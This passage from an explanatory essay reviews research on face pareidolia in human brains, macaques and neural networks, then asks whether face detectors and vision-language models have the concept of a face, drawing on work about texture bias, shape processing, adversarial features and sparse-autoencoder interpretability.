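Wardle and colleagues found that 160 milliseconds after an image appeared, brain responses to illusory faces were more similar to those for human faces than responses to matched objects were. By 260 milliseconds, responses to illusory faces had grouped with those for the objects.

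In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) reanalysed the same recordings, measuring how well each of the two predictions in the table fitted while holding the other constant. The likeness to real faces peaked at 165 milliseconds, with a correlation of 0.08, and the likeness to objects at 255 milliseconds, with a correlation of 0.20. From 130 milliseconds onwards, the likeness to objects was always stronger. The brain therefore seems to respond to the outlet mostly as an object, with a brief shift towards faces, rather than treating it as a real face first and correcting itself later.

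These correlations are small, although the shift towards faces was statistically reliable. Squaring them gives the share of the variation that each prediction explains, about 0.6% for the likeness to faces and 4% for the likeness to objects. Even a correct hypothesis would fall far short of 100%, because MEG recordings are noisy and the predictions ignore all differences between pictures of the same kind.

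The early response probably depends partly on simple features. Wardle and colleagues compared the brain recordings with a computer model of how visual detail is spread across a picture. The model's main match with the recordings began at 95 milliseconds. People's ratings of how face-like the pictures were began to match at 120 milliseconds and matched best at 170. The ratings fitted the recordings better overall, so simple features are not the whole explanation.

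People keep seeing the face long after this early response has faded and the activity has returned to an object-like pattern at 260 milliseconds. The recordings don't show what sustains the illusion.

### Macaques and their face cells

Rhesus monkeys also seem to see illusory faces, which suggests that pareidolia doesn't come only from growing up with cartoons of talking teapots and smiling cars. Taubert, Wardle and colleagues (2017) tested five macaques in *Face pareidolia in the rhesus monkey*, showing them photographs in pairs, according to Discover. The monkeys looked longer at objects with illusory faces than at similar objects without them or even the faces of other monkeys. Their gaze settled on the "eyes" and "mouth" of the illusory faces. Taubert and colleagues concluded that humans and other primates share a broadly tuned system for detecting faces.

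A later study casts doubt on whether the monkeys were responding to the pictures' resemblance to faces. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, recorded from two brain regions in eight macaques. Many of the recording sites responded more strongly to faces than to other things, and these sites also tended to respond more strongly to illusory faces than to matched objects. But people's ratings of how face-like the pictures were explained about 2% or less of the variation in the responses.

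Sharma and colleagues then cut each picture into quarters, which they either shuffled or showed separately. The table gives the difference between the responses to illusory faces and matched objects, as a percentage of that difference for whole pictures. The last column gives the same comparison for people's ratings.

| Version | Central region | Anterior region | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
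| Quarters shuffled | 37% | 57% | 15% |
| Only the quarters with "eyes" | 75% | 78% | 16% |

The "eyes" in these pictures were parts of objects, such as an egg yolk. On their own they hardly looked like a face to people, but they produced most of the extra response in the macaques' face cells. People need the whole arrangement to see a face. Some rated the shuffled pictures as slightly face-like, but these were mainly people who said they had mentally put the quarters back together. Turning a picture upside down also severely weakens the illusion, even though all the parts are still there, according to *Dynamic brain communication underwriting face pareidolia*.

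Sharma and colleagues also modelled each recording site using only its responses to ordinary objects. These models predicted quite accurately which sites would favour illusory faces, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.76 in the two regions. The cells may therefore respond to general features, such as small round shapes, that happen to be common in illusory faces. Such features may also have drawn the monkeys' gaze, since macaques tend to look at small round parts of objects that have no face.

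The experiment cannot show whether monkeys differ from people or whether the responses of single cells differ from what an animal perceives. It compared recordings from monkeys with ratings from people, and monkeys cannot say whether they see a face.

Macaque face cells also use context. The paper *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* found that these cells respond to the part of a picture where a body suggests a face should be, even if something else is there. RetinaFace's score similarly depends on the surroundings.

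### Faces in pure noise

Someone might see a face in random noise even though it has no parts laid out roughly like a face, as an outlet does. *I've just seen a face* (Tomonaga, 2025) distinguishes two ways this could happen. One is an automatic response to certain arrangements, such as an inverted triangle with more detail at the top. The other is an active search for faces, guided by what the viewer expects.

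Expectation probably matters more for seeing faces in noise than in objects. The people who counted faces in Hamilton and colleagues' noise pictures knew they were supposed to look for them, unlike those who judged the tilt of Wardle and colleagues' photographs. Wardle and colleagues also cite an experiment in which brain activity increased within 500 milliseconds, partly in frontal areas, when people mistakenly thought they saw a face in white noise.

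*Neural mechanisms underlying visual pareidolia processing* reports another experiment, in which a face-selective area was more active when people saw illusory faces than when they saw illusory letters. The researchers proposed that visual input and expectation work together. That may well be true for visual noise, but it doesn't mean that people need to expect a face to see one in an outlet.

### Five networks with different training

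Gupta and Dobs used neural networks to study why the brain's response to faces is so broadly tuned. They trained five networks with the same design (VGG16) on different tasks. The training pictures showed 1,714 people and 423 categories of object, and none of the networks was trained on illusory faces. "Identifying" faces meant naming the person, while "detecting" faces or objects meant putting all faces, or all objects, into a single category.

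The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare each network with the MEG recordings. They also tested which parts of the illusory faces contributed to the answer "face". The table shows the results of both analyses.

| Training task | Highest correlation with the brain | Share of the "eye" area that counted towards "face" | Share of the "mouth" area that did |
|---|---|---|---|
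| Identify faces and categorise objects | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Categorise objects | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Categorise objects and detect faces | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Identify faces | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Identify faces and detect objects | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

The three networks that had learned to categorise objects matched the brain better. The network trained on both full tasks did not match it best, although Gupta and Dobs had expected it to.

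These correlations cover all 96 pictures, so a network could score well by matching how the brain responds to ordinary objects or human faces. They also peaked at 240 to 245 milliseconds, when the brain's response to illusory faces was most object-like. Gupta and Dobs therefore estimated how much of each match came only from the likeness between illusory and real faces. This likeness accounted for 0.21% of the variation for the network trained on both tasks, 0.18% and 0.17% for the other two object-trained networks, and 0.10% and 0.07% for the remaining two. The order fits their hypothesis, but the differences among the top three are too small to be strong evidence.

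The last two columns come from an occlusion test. Gupta and Dobs gave each network a new output with only two answers, "face" and "object", and trained it on 1,000 pictures of each. They then covered one small area of an illusory face at a time and measured how the score for each answer changed. An area counted towards "face" if covering it lowered the "face" score. Finally, they outlined the "eyes" and "mouth" by hand in all 32 pictures and calculated what share of each outlined area counted towards "face".

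In the network trained on both tasks, much more of the "eye" area counted towards "face" than towards "object". In the other four networks, about equal amounts counted towards each answer, or more counted towards "object". Earlier research had found that people rely mainly on the eyes to see illusory faces, so Gupta and Dobs concluded that only the network trained on both tasks used face-like parts as people do.

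This conclusion depends almost entirely on the eyes. Three of the other networks relied nearly as much on the mouth and on the face area as a whole. The test counts every pixel that raised the score, whether by a little or a lot, so a share of 0.72 doesn't measure how important the eyes were. It also doesn't mean that the network answered "face", because the researchers mapped the evidence for both answers in every picture. The study used one network per task and 32 pictures, so the difference could also be partly due to chance in training.

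Simple features mattered here too. When Gupta and Dobs evened out properties such as brightness across the pictures, illusory faces became substantially less similar to real faces in all five networks, but their similarity to objects hardly changed.

The results suggest that pareidolia could be a by-product of learning to recognise both individual people and many kinds of object. This explanation is broader than Hamilton and colleagues', which is based on animal faces. The network trained only to identify people separated real faces from illusory ones most sharply, which fits the behaviour of face detectors trained only on human faces, since they rarely mistake illusory faces for real ones.

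### Networks without training on faces

Neural networks can show some response to faces without any training. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave random weights to AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and showed it faces and other objects. They then looked for face-selective units, which are single points in a feature map that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. In the last convolutional layer, about 250 of the 43,264 units passed their statistical test. The test allowed one false result in 1,000, so chance alone would produce at most about 43.

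These units also responded more strongly to faces than to other objects in other picture collections. They did not do so when the faces were cut into small pieces and shuffled, so they seemed to depend on the arrangement of the whole face. The macaque cells in Sharma and colleagues' study behaved differently, but they were tested with shuffled quarters, which leave more of each part intact than small pieces do.

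Baek and colleagues also found units that preferred other things, such as flowers. Among tens of thousands of random combinations of light and dark, a few will probably match almost any category whose members share a layout. Faces have an unusually consistent layout, so the units that prefer them don't require a special mechanism.

*Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups* (Grossman, Gaziv and colleagues, 2019) used recordings from electrodes in the brains of 33 patients to measure which faces produced similar responses. A network trained to recognise people matched these similarities in its middle layers, and so did one trained on objects. The match almost disappeared when the weights were random. An untrained network may therefore contain units that separate faces from flowers without representing the differences between faces as the brain does.

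Training a network on objects also gives it much of what it needs to detect faces. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five networks trained on objects and retrained only the last layer of each to sort pictures into faces and objects. All five classified more than 97% of new pictures correctly. The networks labelled 13% to 20% of 300 illusory faces as faces, compared with 5% to 7% of 300 ordinary objects.

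The ordinary objects came from a different collection and were not matched to the illusory faces, so some of this gap could reflect the style of the photographs. The networks may also have seen faces during training. Gupta and Dobs note that many pictures of objects in ImageNet, the networks' main source of training pictures, also contain faces. Zhao and colleagues point out that faces in ImageNet are now blurred, but this matters only if the networks learned from the blurred version.

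In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks on another collection with all animal pictures removed, and the networks still responded to illusory faces. Animal faces may increase pareidolia in a network, as Hamilton and colleagues found, but they don't seem necessary for it.

### One score and two descriptions

People quickly see the illusory face while still recognizing the object. A feedforward detector such as RetinaFace, which passes each picture through its layers once, gives only a face score for each candidate box. A blurred visitor and a flower pot with a clear illusory face might both score 0.6. Vision-language models could in principle report both the face and the object, but those that Chen and colleagues tested often treated "face" as meaning "human".

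The contrast is less sharp inside the network. In Gupta and Dobs's network trained on both tasks, the later layers placed illusory faces fairly close to real faces (correlations of up to 0.25) and even closer to objects (up to 0.36). Those layers held the information for both descriptions, and a different output layer might have reported both. A camera could similarly run a general object detector alongside its face detector, and withhold the face alert if the object detector found a flower pot in the same box with a high score. This wouldn't help with a face printed on a T-shirt, because the object detector would find a person wearing a shirt, as it would for an ordinary visitor.

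The brain's two kinds of likeness peaked about 90 milliseconds apart, whereas those in the object-trained networks peaked in the same or neighbouring layers. Gupta and Dobs suggest that the brain's later peak involves feedback from later stages of processing to earlier ones. None of the networks they tested had feedback, so this remains a guess.

Wardle and colleagues also showed people clear photographs of whole objects, whereas someone glancing at a dark porch might well mistake a flower pot for a visitor. In a study by Vondrick and colleagues, people given only the information in a detector's features found cars about as well as the detector did. Some of the difference between a person and a camera may therefore come from the information each receives rather than how each processes it.

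## Whether a classifier that finds faces has the concept of a face

Mistaking a car tyre for a face does not by itself show that a doorbell's software lacks the concept of a face. People have the concept, yet they see faces in electrical outlets and mistake coats for intruders in the dark. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that someone can have a concept and still be badly wrong about what it refers to. For example, a patient who wrongly believes that arthritis occurs in muscles still has the concept of arthritis.

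Judging a system's concept of a face by how often it mistakes objects such as tyres and outlets for faces would also give odd results. RetinaFace accepted only about 1% of the illusory faces that people had marked, so by that test it would have a better concept of a face than people do. We can learn more from an error if we also know what caused it and what the system did next. For example, a person who sees a face in a tyre normally still treats it as a tyre.

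### Three standards for having a concept

Philosophers disagree about whether concepts are mental representations, abilities or abstract meanings, the three main views described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005). On the abilities view, having the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain conclusions about them. A classifier could therefore be judged by whether it sorts correctly or by whether it draws correct inferences. It could also be judged by whether its sorting depends on the right features.

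Sorting things correctly is the easiest standard to meet for having a concept. It fits prototype theory, which says that something falls under a concept if it has enough of the typical properties. The theory helps explain why people judge that an apple is a fruit faster than they judge that a plum is one. RetinaFace's score works much as the theory describes, because it adds up evidence and no single feature is essential.

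The theory explains considered judgements less well. Most people, even children, think that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. They judge by what they believe makes an animal a dog, whatever it looks like. Cases like this suggest a feature standard, which requires a system to sort faces by properties connected with being a face, not by things that merely tend to appear alongside faces.

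The inference standard is associated with the philosopher Robert Brandom. Someone could train a parrot to say "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot would then share with a human observer what Brandom, in *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation*, calls a "reliable differential responsive disposition", a dependable tendency to respond differently to red things than to other things. On his view, the parrot still lacks the concept of red if it doesn't understand that a red thing is not green.

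In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) distinguishes concepts that only label from concepts that describe, and ties meaning to the role a claim plays in reasoning. Someone who understands "that is a face" can give reasons for it, say what follows from it and recognise what would rule it out. They know that a face belongs to a head, that a printed face is flat, and that a person at the door can leave.

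### Texture and shape

Modern face detectors largely meet the sorting standard on ordinary photographs. This doesn't show how they do it, because several rules may sort the same training examples correctly. A network may have learned a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training pictures but not reliably elsewhere. If most visitors in the training clips stood under a lit porch lamp, a model could learn to report a visitor whenever the lamp was on. Testing it on more clips from the same porches would not reveal the problem.

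Texture became the best-known candidate for the cue that classifiers rely on after Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another. For a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and neither of its next two answers was a cat. People mostly identified the pictures by shape. The same network learned to rely on shape when trained on pictures with altered textures, so its preference for texture did not come from its design alone.

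An electrical outlet presents a similar conflict because it is laid out like a face but has the surface texture of plastic. A detector that relied on texture would reject it. Reliance on texture may be one reason RetinaFace accepts so few illusory faces, though the absence of a head outline could also explain it.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the test favoured texture in networks and shape in people. The texture covered the background as well as the object, and people answered by clicking icons that showed outlines. The test also measures which cue a model follows when shape and texture conflict, not how much it needs each cue in an ordinary picture.

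Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs of objects such as aeroplanes, knives and ovens. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, and 83% when the researchers cut each picture into nine tiles and shuffled them. With 36 tiles it kept only 28%, so they concluded that it relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a part. In the same 36-tile test, people kept 76%, a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%.

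Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, questioned this conclusion. A network may lose accuracy because it needs the missing cue or because the alteration destroyed more of the useful information, and cutting a picture into 36 tiles may simply do more damage than smoothing it. To compare alterations fairly, they measured how well a fixed set of image features separates the categories. If J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, then

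damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

If J is 3 for the original images and 1.8 after blurring, the damage is 0.4, the fraction of J lost. A fair comparison uses a shape distortion that also lowers J to 1.8. When Jiang and colleagues compared blur and distortion at similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. This suggests that these networks rely more on texture than on shape. Vision transformers generally kept more accuracy than the convolutional networks under both alterations.

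The dispute is unsettled because the result depends on how one measures damage. Jiang and colleagues chose the image features by hand and fitted the scale to the same 800 pictures they then altered. Other features might match the blurs and distortions differently. These experiments also tested object and animal recognition, so they give only indirect evidence about face detectors. However, ResNet-50 was also the larger of the two backbones in Hamilton and colleagues' tests of RetinaFace.

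### Whether the arrangement matters

A network that relies on local shape may still ignore how the parts fit together. Brendel and Bethge built networks called BagNets that do this by design. A BagNet scores small patches of a picture separately and adds up the results:

score = Σ s(patchᵢ)

A BagNet scores an image by adding up evidence from small patches, regardless of where they are, so one trained on faces would give a face and a jumble of its parts roughly the same score. BagNets still classify ordinary photographs quite well, so a good result on a standard test is weak evidence that a network uses an image's overall layout.

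Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, made a test that a network can't pass by recognising parts of an image while ignoring their arrangement. They used an image generator to make 16 square patches that show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another, and did the same for other pairs from nine categories. A model scored a point only if it recognised both pictures in a pair, which random guessing would achieve for 1 in 81 pairs, or about 1.2%.

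Sensitivity to the arrangement ranged from almost none to nearly human across the 86 models tested. BagNets performed near chance. The table compares three vision transformers.

| Model | What it learned from | Accuracy on ImageNet | Pairs with both pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled pictures | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Unlabelled pictures | 84.1% | 61.1% |

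The first two models have almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but SigLIP recognised more than three times as many pairs. Training networks on pictures with altered textures made them favour shape over texture but hardly improved their scores on this test. A network can therefore stop relying on texture without learning to use the overall arrangement.

Doshi and colleagues also changed how DINOv2 combines information from different patches. The model did much worse on the pairs when each patch in the middle layers could draw only on its close neighbours, but its score hardly changed when each could draw only on more distant patches. This is good evidence that the model relies on relations across the picture rather than clues at the borders between patches.

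The claim that networks respond only to textures and loose parts therefore no longer holds for the best of these models. But the test used painted objects and animals, and a doorbell may well use a small convolutional network with different training.

Rearranged faces give a more direct test, because a detector that still reports a face after the parts are shuffled can't have depended on the whole arrangement. When Chen and colleagues shuffled their illusory faces, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" less often, while CLIP answered it more often.

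A detector's failure to find upside-down faces is harder to interpret. The parts of an upside-down face keep the same positions relative to one another, but a detector trained almost entirely on upright faces might miss it because it is unfamiliar. People also find illusory faces much harder to see upside down, even though they have the concept of a face.

### Features people don't use

So far, "the right features" has mostly meant the features people use, but there is a serious objection to this. A change too small for people to notice can make a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers first thought such networks had learned random quirks of their training pictures. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes two results from Ilyas and colleagues that count against this explanation.

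In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on pictures altered in this way. The labels matched the imperceptible changes, so they looked wrong to a person, yet the networks classified ordinary new pictures well. In the other, they removed the imperceptible features from the training pictures, and the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. The imperceptible features must therefore carry information about the categories.

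On this view, a feature that predicts correctly in new pictures is a real feature of the things in them, even if people can't perceive it. Buckner compares such features to the strong colours that birds see in plumage that looks drab to us. A face detector that picked up the fine grain of skin might be using a better feature than the layout of the eyes and mouth, because an electrical outlet is much more likely to have a face-like layout than a skin-like grain. The feature standard should therefore require that a feature be reliably connected with faces, not that people use it.

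Buckner agrees that these features are useful but warns against treating everything that predicts well as a property of the object. A lens flare reveals where a light source is, but the camera's lens produces the flare, and it isn't an object in the scene. Buckner calls this an artefact, distinct from both signal and noise. Someone who mistakes a flare for an object has misread a product of the camera, which doesn't mean they lack knowledge of objects.

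Some of a network's errors may be of this kind. For example, the waves DINOv3 produces in response to random noise come from the network, not the noise, so they are little evidence of what it has learned about any particular object.

Buckner suggests finding out which design choices produce which features, and checking whether different methods arrive at the same features. If several unrelated detectors report the same tyre as a face, the cause is less likely to be peculiar to one network. But detectors often share training pictures, so they may have learned the same shortcut. He also suggests intervening on a feature to see whether the expected effect follows.

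### Looking for a face feature inside a network

A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which researchers train on the numbers inside a network. It turns the list of numbers x that a layer produces into a longer list f(x) in which most entries are zero, then rebuilds x by adding up a fixed pattern dᵢ for each active entry:

x ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) × dᵢ

Ideally, each entry stands for something recognisable, such as fur, wheels or faces. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires that people can understand an explanation of a vision model, test it in controlled experiments and use it to change the model's behaviour precisely.

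Suppose one entry is active whenever a picture contains a face. A researcher may label it "face", but so far this is only a correlation. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes this point even about features that match the correct answer perfectly. To test such a feature, it sets the entry to zero and compares the effect on the target with the average effect on everything else:

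specificity = drop in the target / average change in the others

If removing the "face" entry lowers the face output by 0.8 and changes the other outputs by 0.02 on average, the specificity (the ratio of the two changes) is 40. If the other outputs change by 0.7 on average, the specificity is about 1.1, and the removal has only damaged the network in general.

The place where a feature is active can also be misleading, because a vision transformer mixes information from across the picture. A feature might be active over a hat because there is a face below it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) looks for the patches that cause the activity. To check the result, it starts with a blank picture, adds patches in order of their estimated importance and measures how quickly the activity returns. Choosing patches by their estimated importance did much better on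 this test than choosing the ones where the feature was most active.

Even a real feature may contribute little to a network's final answer. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the features most important for reconstructing a network's internal values need not be the ones that help it classify pictures.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) suppressed chosen features in CLIP, which made the model less likely to be misled by words written in a picture. They also improved its results on a task using CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. But every picture in CelebA contains a face, so this task can't show whether a feature separates faces from other things.

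No one seems to have clearly tested for a general face feature yet. Suppressing such a feature should make a detector miss faces but not dogs or cars, and activating it on a picture of a bare wall should make the detector report a face. A researcher could then suppress the feature on a picture of a tyre that the detector mistakes for a face. If the false report disappeared, the tyre would have activated the same feature as real faces; otherwise, something else would have caused the report.

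### What follows from a report of a face

Passing that test would show that the detector has a face feature and uses it, but not that anything else follows when it reports a face. In RetinaFace, almost nothing else follows, because the score and the landmarks are separate outputs. The score isn't based on the predicted eye positions, and a low score doesn't remove them.

The rest of the camera's software acts on the classifier's detection. It may compare the face with a library, send an alert or apply a rule that heads are attached to people. Such rules serve some of the same purposes as a person's inferences, but only in cases a programmer has provided for. When B.J. May's Nest doorbell detected the Batman on his shirt, the linked system responded to the "unfamiliar face" by locking the door. This makes sense for a stranger, but the system apparently had no rule for withdrawing the conclusion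 that a stranger was there if the face was printed on cloth.

A vision-language model can state many of the relevant inferences. If asked whether a face on a poster can walk away, a capable model would probably say no and explain why. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that language models seem to represent a word through the words that appear around it. It suggests that this makes it more plausible that speakers of the same language share many of the inferences attached to a word, though it doesn't show that the models understand those words.

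*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also found some evidence that pictures and text about the same concept activate overlapping features in LLaVA-1.5, though this result was exploratory and based on examples. A strong overlap could connect a picture of a face to what the model can say about faces.

A model can also describe a person when nothing in the picture supports the description. Qwen2-VL did this with a plain patch of colour, though it could have gone on to draw correct conclusions about people. One correct answer is poor evidence that a model has the concept if its use of "human" depends on the prompt as much as it did for two of the three VLMs that Chen and colleagues tested.

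### Concepts in degrees

Some philosophers would say that these requirements are too strict. Carruthers (2012) argues that even invertebrates have genuine concepts. Quilty-Dunn holds that concepts are representations of a certain kind and require no particular mental abilities. He cites experiments to argue that perception contains conceptual representations of objects before a creature can use them in inference. On such a view, a detector that can't reason about faces might still have the concept of a face, but only if it had the right kind of representation.

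Newborn babies are a difficult case for a strict standard, because they tend to follow things laid out like a face with their eyes long before they can say what being a face implies. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science leaves open whether this early representation is a concept.

Brandom looks for a single all-or-nothing difference between people and things such as thermostats and parrots, according to *Articulating Reasons*, a London Review of Books review of one of his books. But his lectures describe at least four layers of concept use, each depending on the ones below. One could accept the layers without the all-or-nothing difference, and say that a detector has the concept of a face to a small degree.

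Treating possession of the concept as a matter of degree is more informative than a plain yes or no, but a single scale would hide that a system can meet one standard and fail another. RetinaFace rejects nearly all illusory faces but can't draw any conclusion from a real one. Qwen2-VL can describe what people do but has described a person in an empty patch. Because they fail different standards, it would be hard to say which has more of the concept.

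### A face printed on a shirt

If a visitor comes to the door wearing a shirt with a realistic face printed on it, a face detector will probably report two faces. In Ibsen and colleagues' test, RetinaFace gave the real and printed faces the same average score. Whether the detector has misclassified the printed face depends on what "face" is supposed to cover. It is correct if the people who labelled the training pictures included posters and prints, but mistaken if the label means a living face.

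The detector may have used suitable features in either case, since the printed face has eyes, a nose and a mouth in the right places. But the features that distinguish a print from a living face, such as its flatness, the folds in the cloth and its position on the chest, made no difference to the average score. The detector also cannot determine that the two faces belong to one visitor, so another program would have to do that.

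A vision-language model could do better by answering that one person is at the door, wearing a shirt with a face on it. That answer would sort the faces correctly and include the inference that a printed face doesn't add a visitor. To test whether it depends on the right features, a researcher could show the model the same visitor in a plain shirt, then the printed shirt on a washing line. The model should report one person and no printed face in the first picture, and a printed face but no person in the second. If it reported a person in both, its correct answer about the original picture may have come from a bias toward reporting someone at the door.

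A person sees the printed face as a face and still expects only one visitor to come in. In poor light they might make the detector's mistake and think a second person is standing there. When the porch light comes on and they see the folds in the cloth, they correct the mistake and also drop the expectations that followed from it, such as that the second person would speak, step aside or need a chair.
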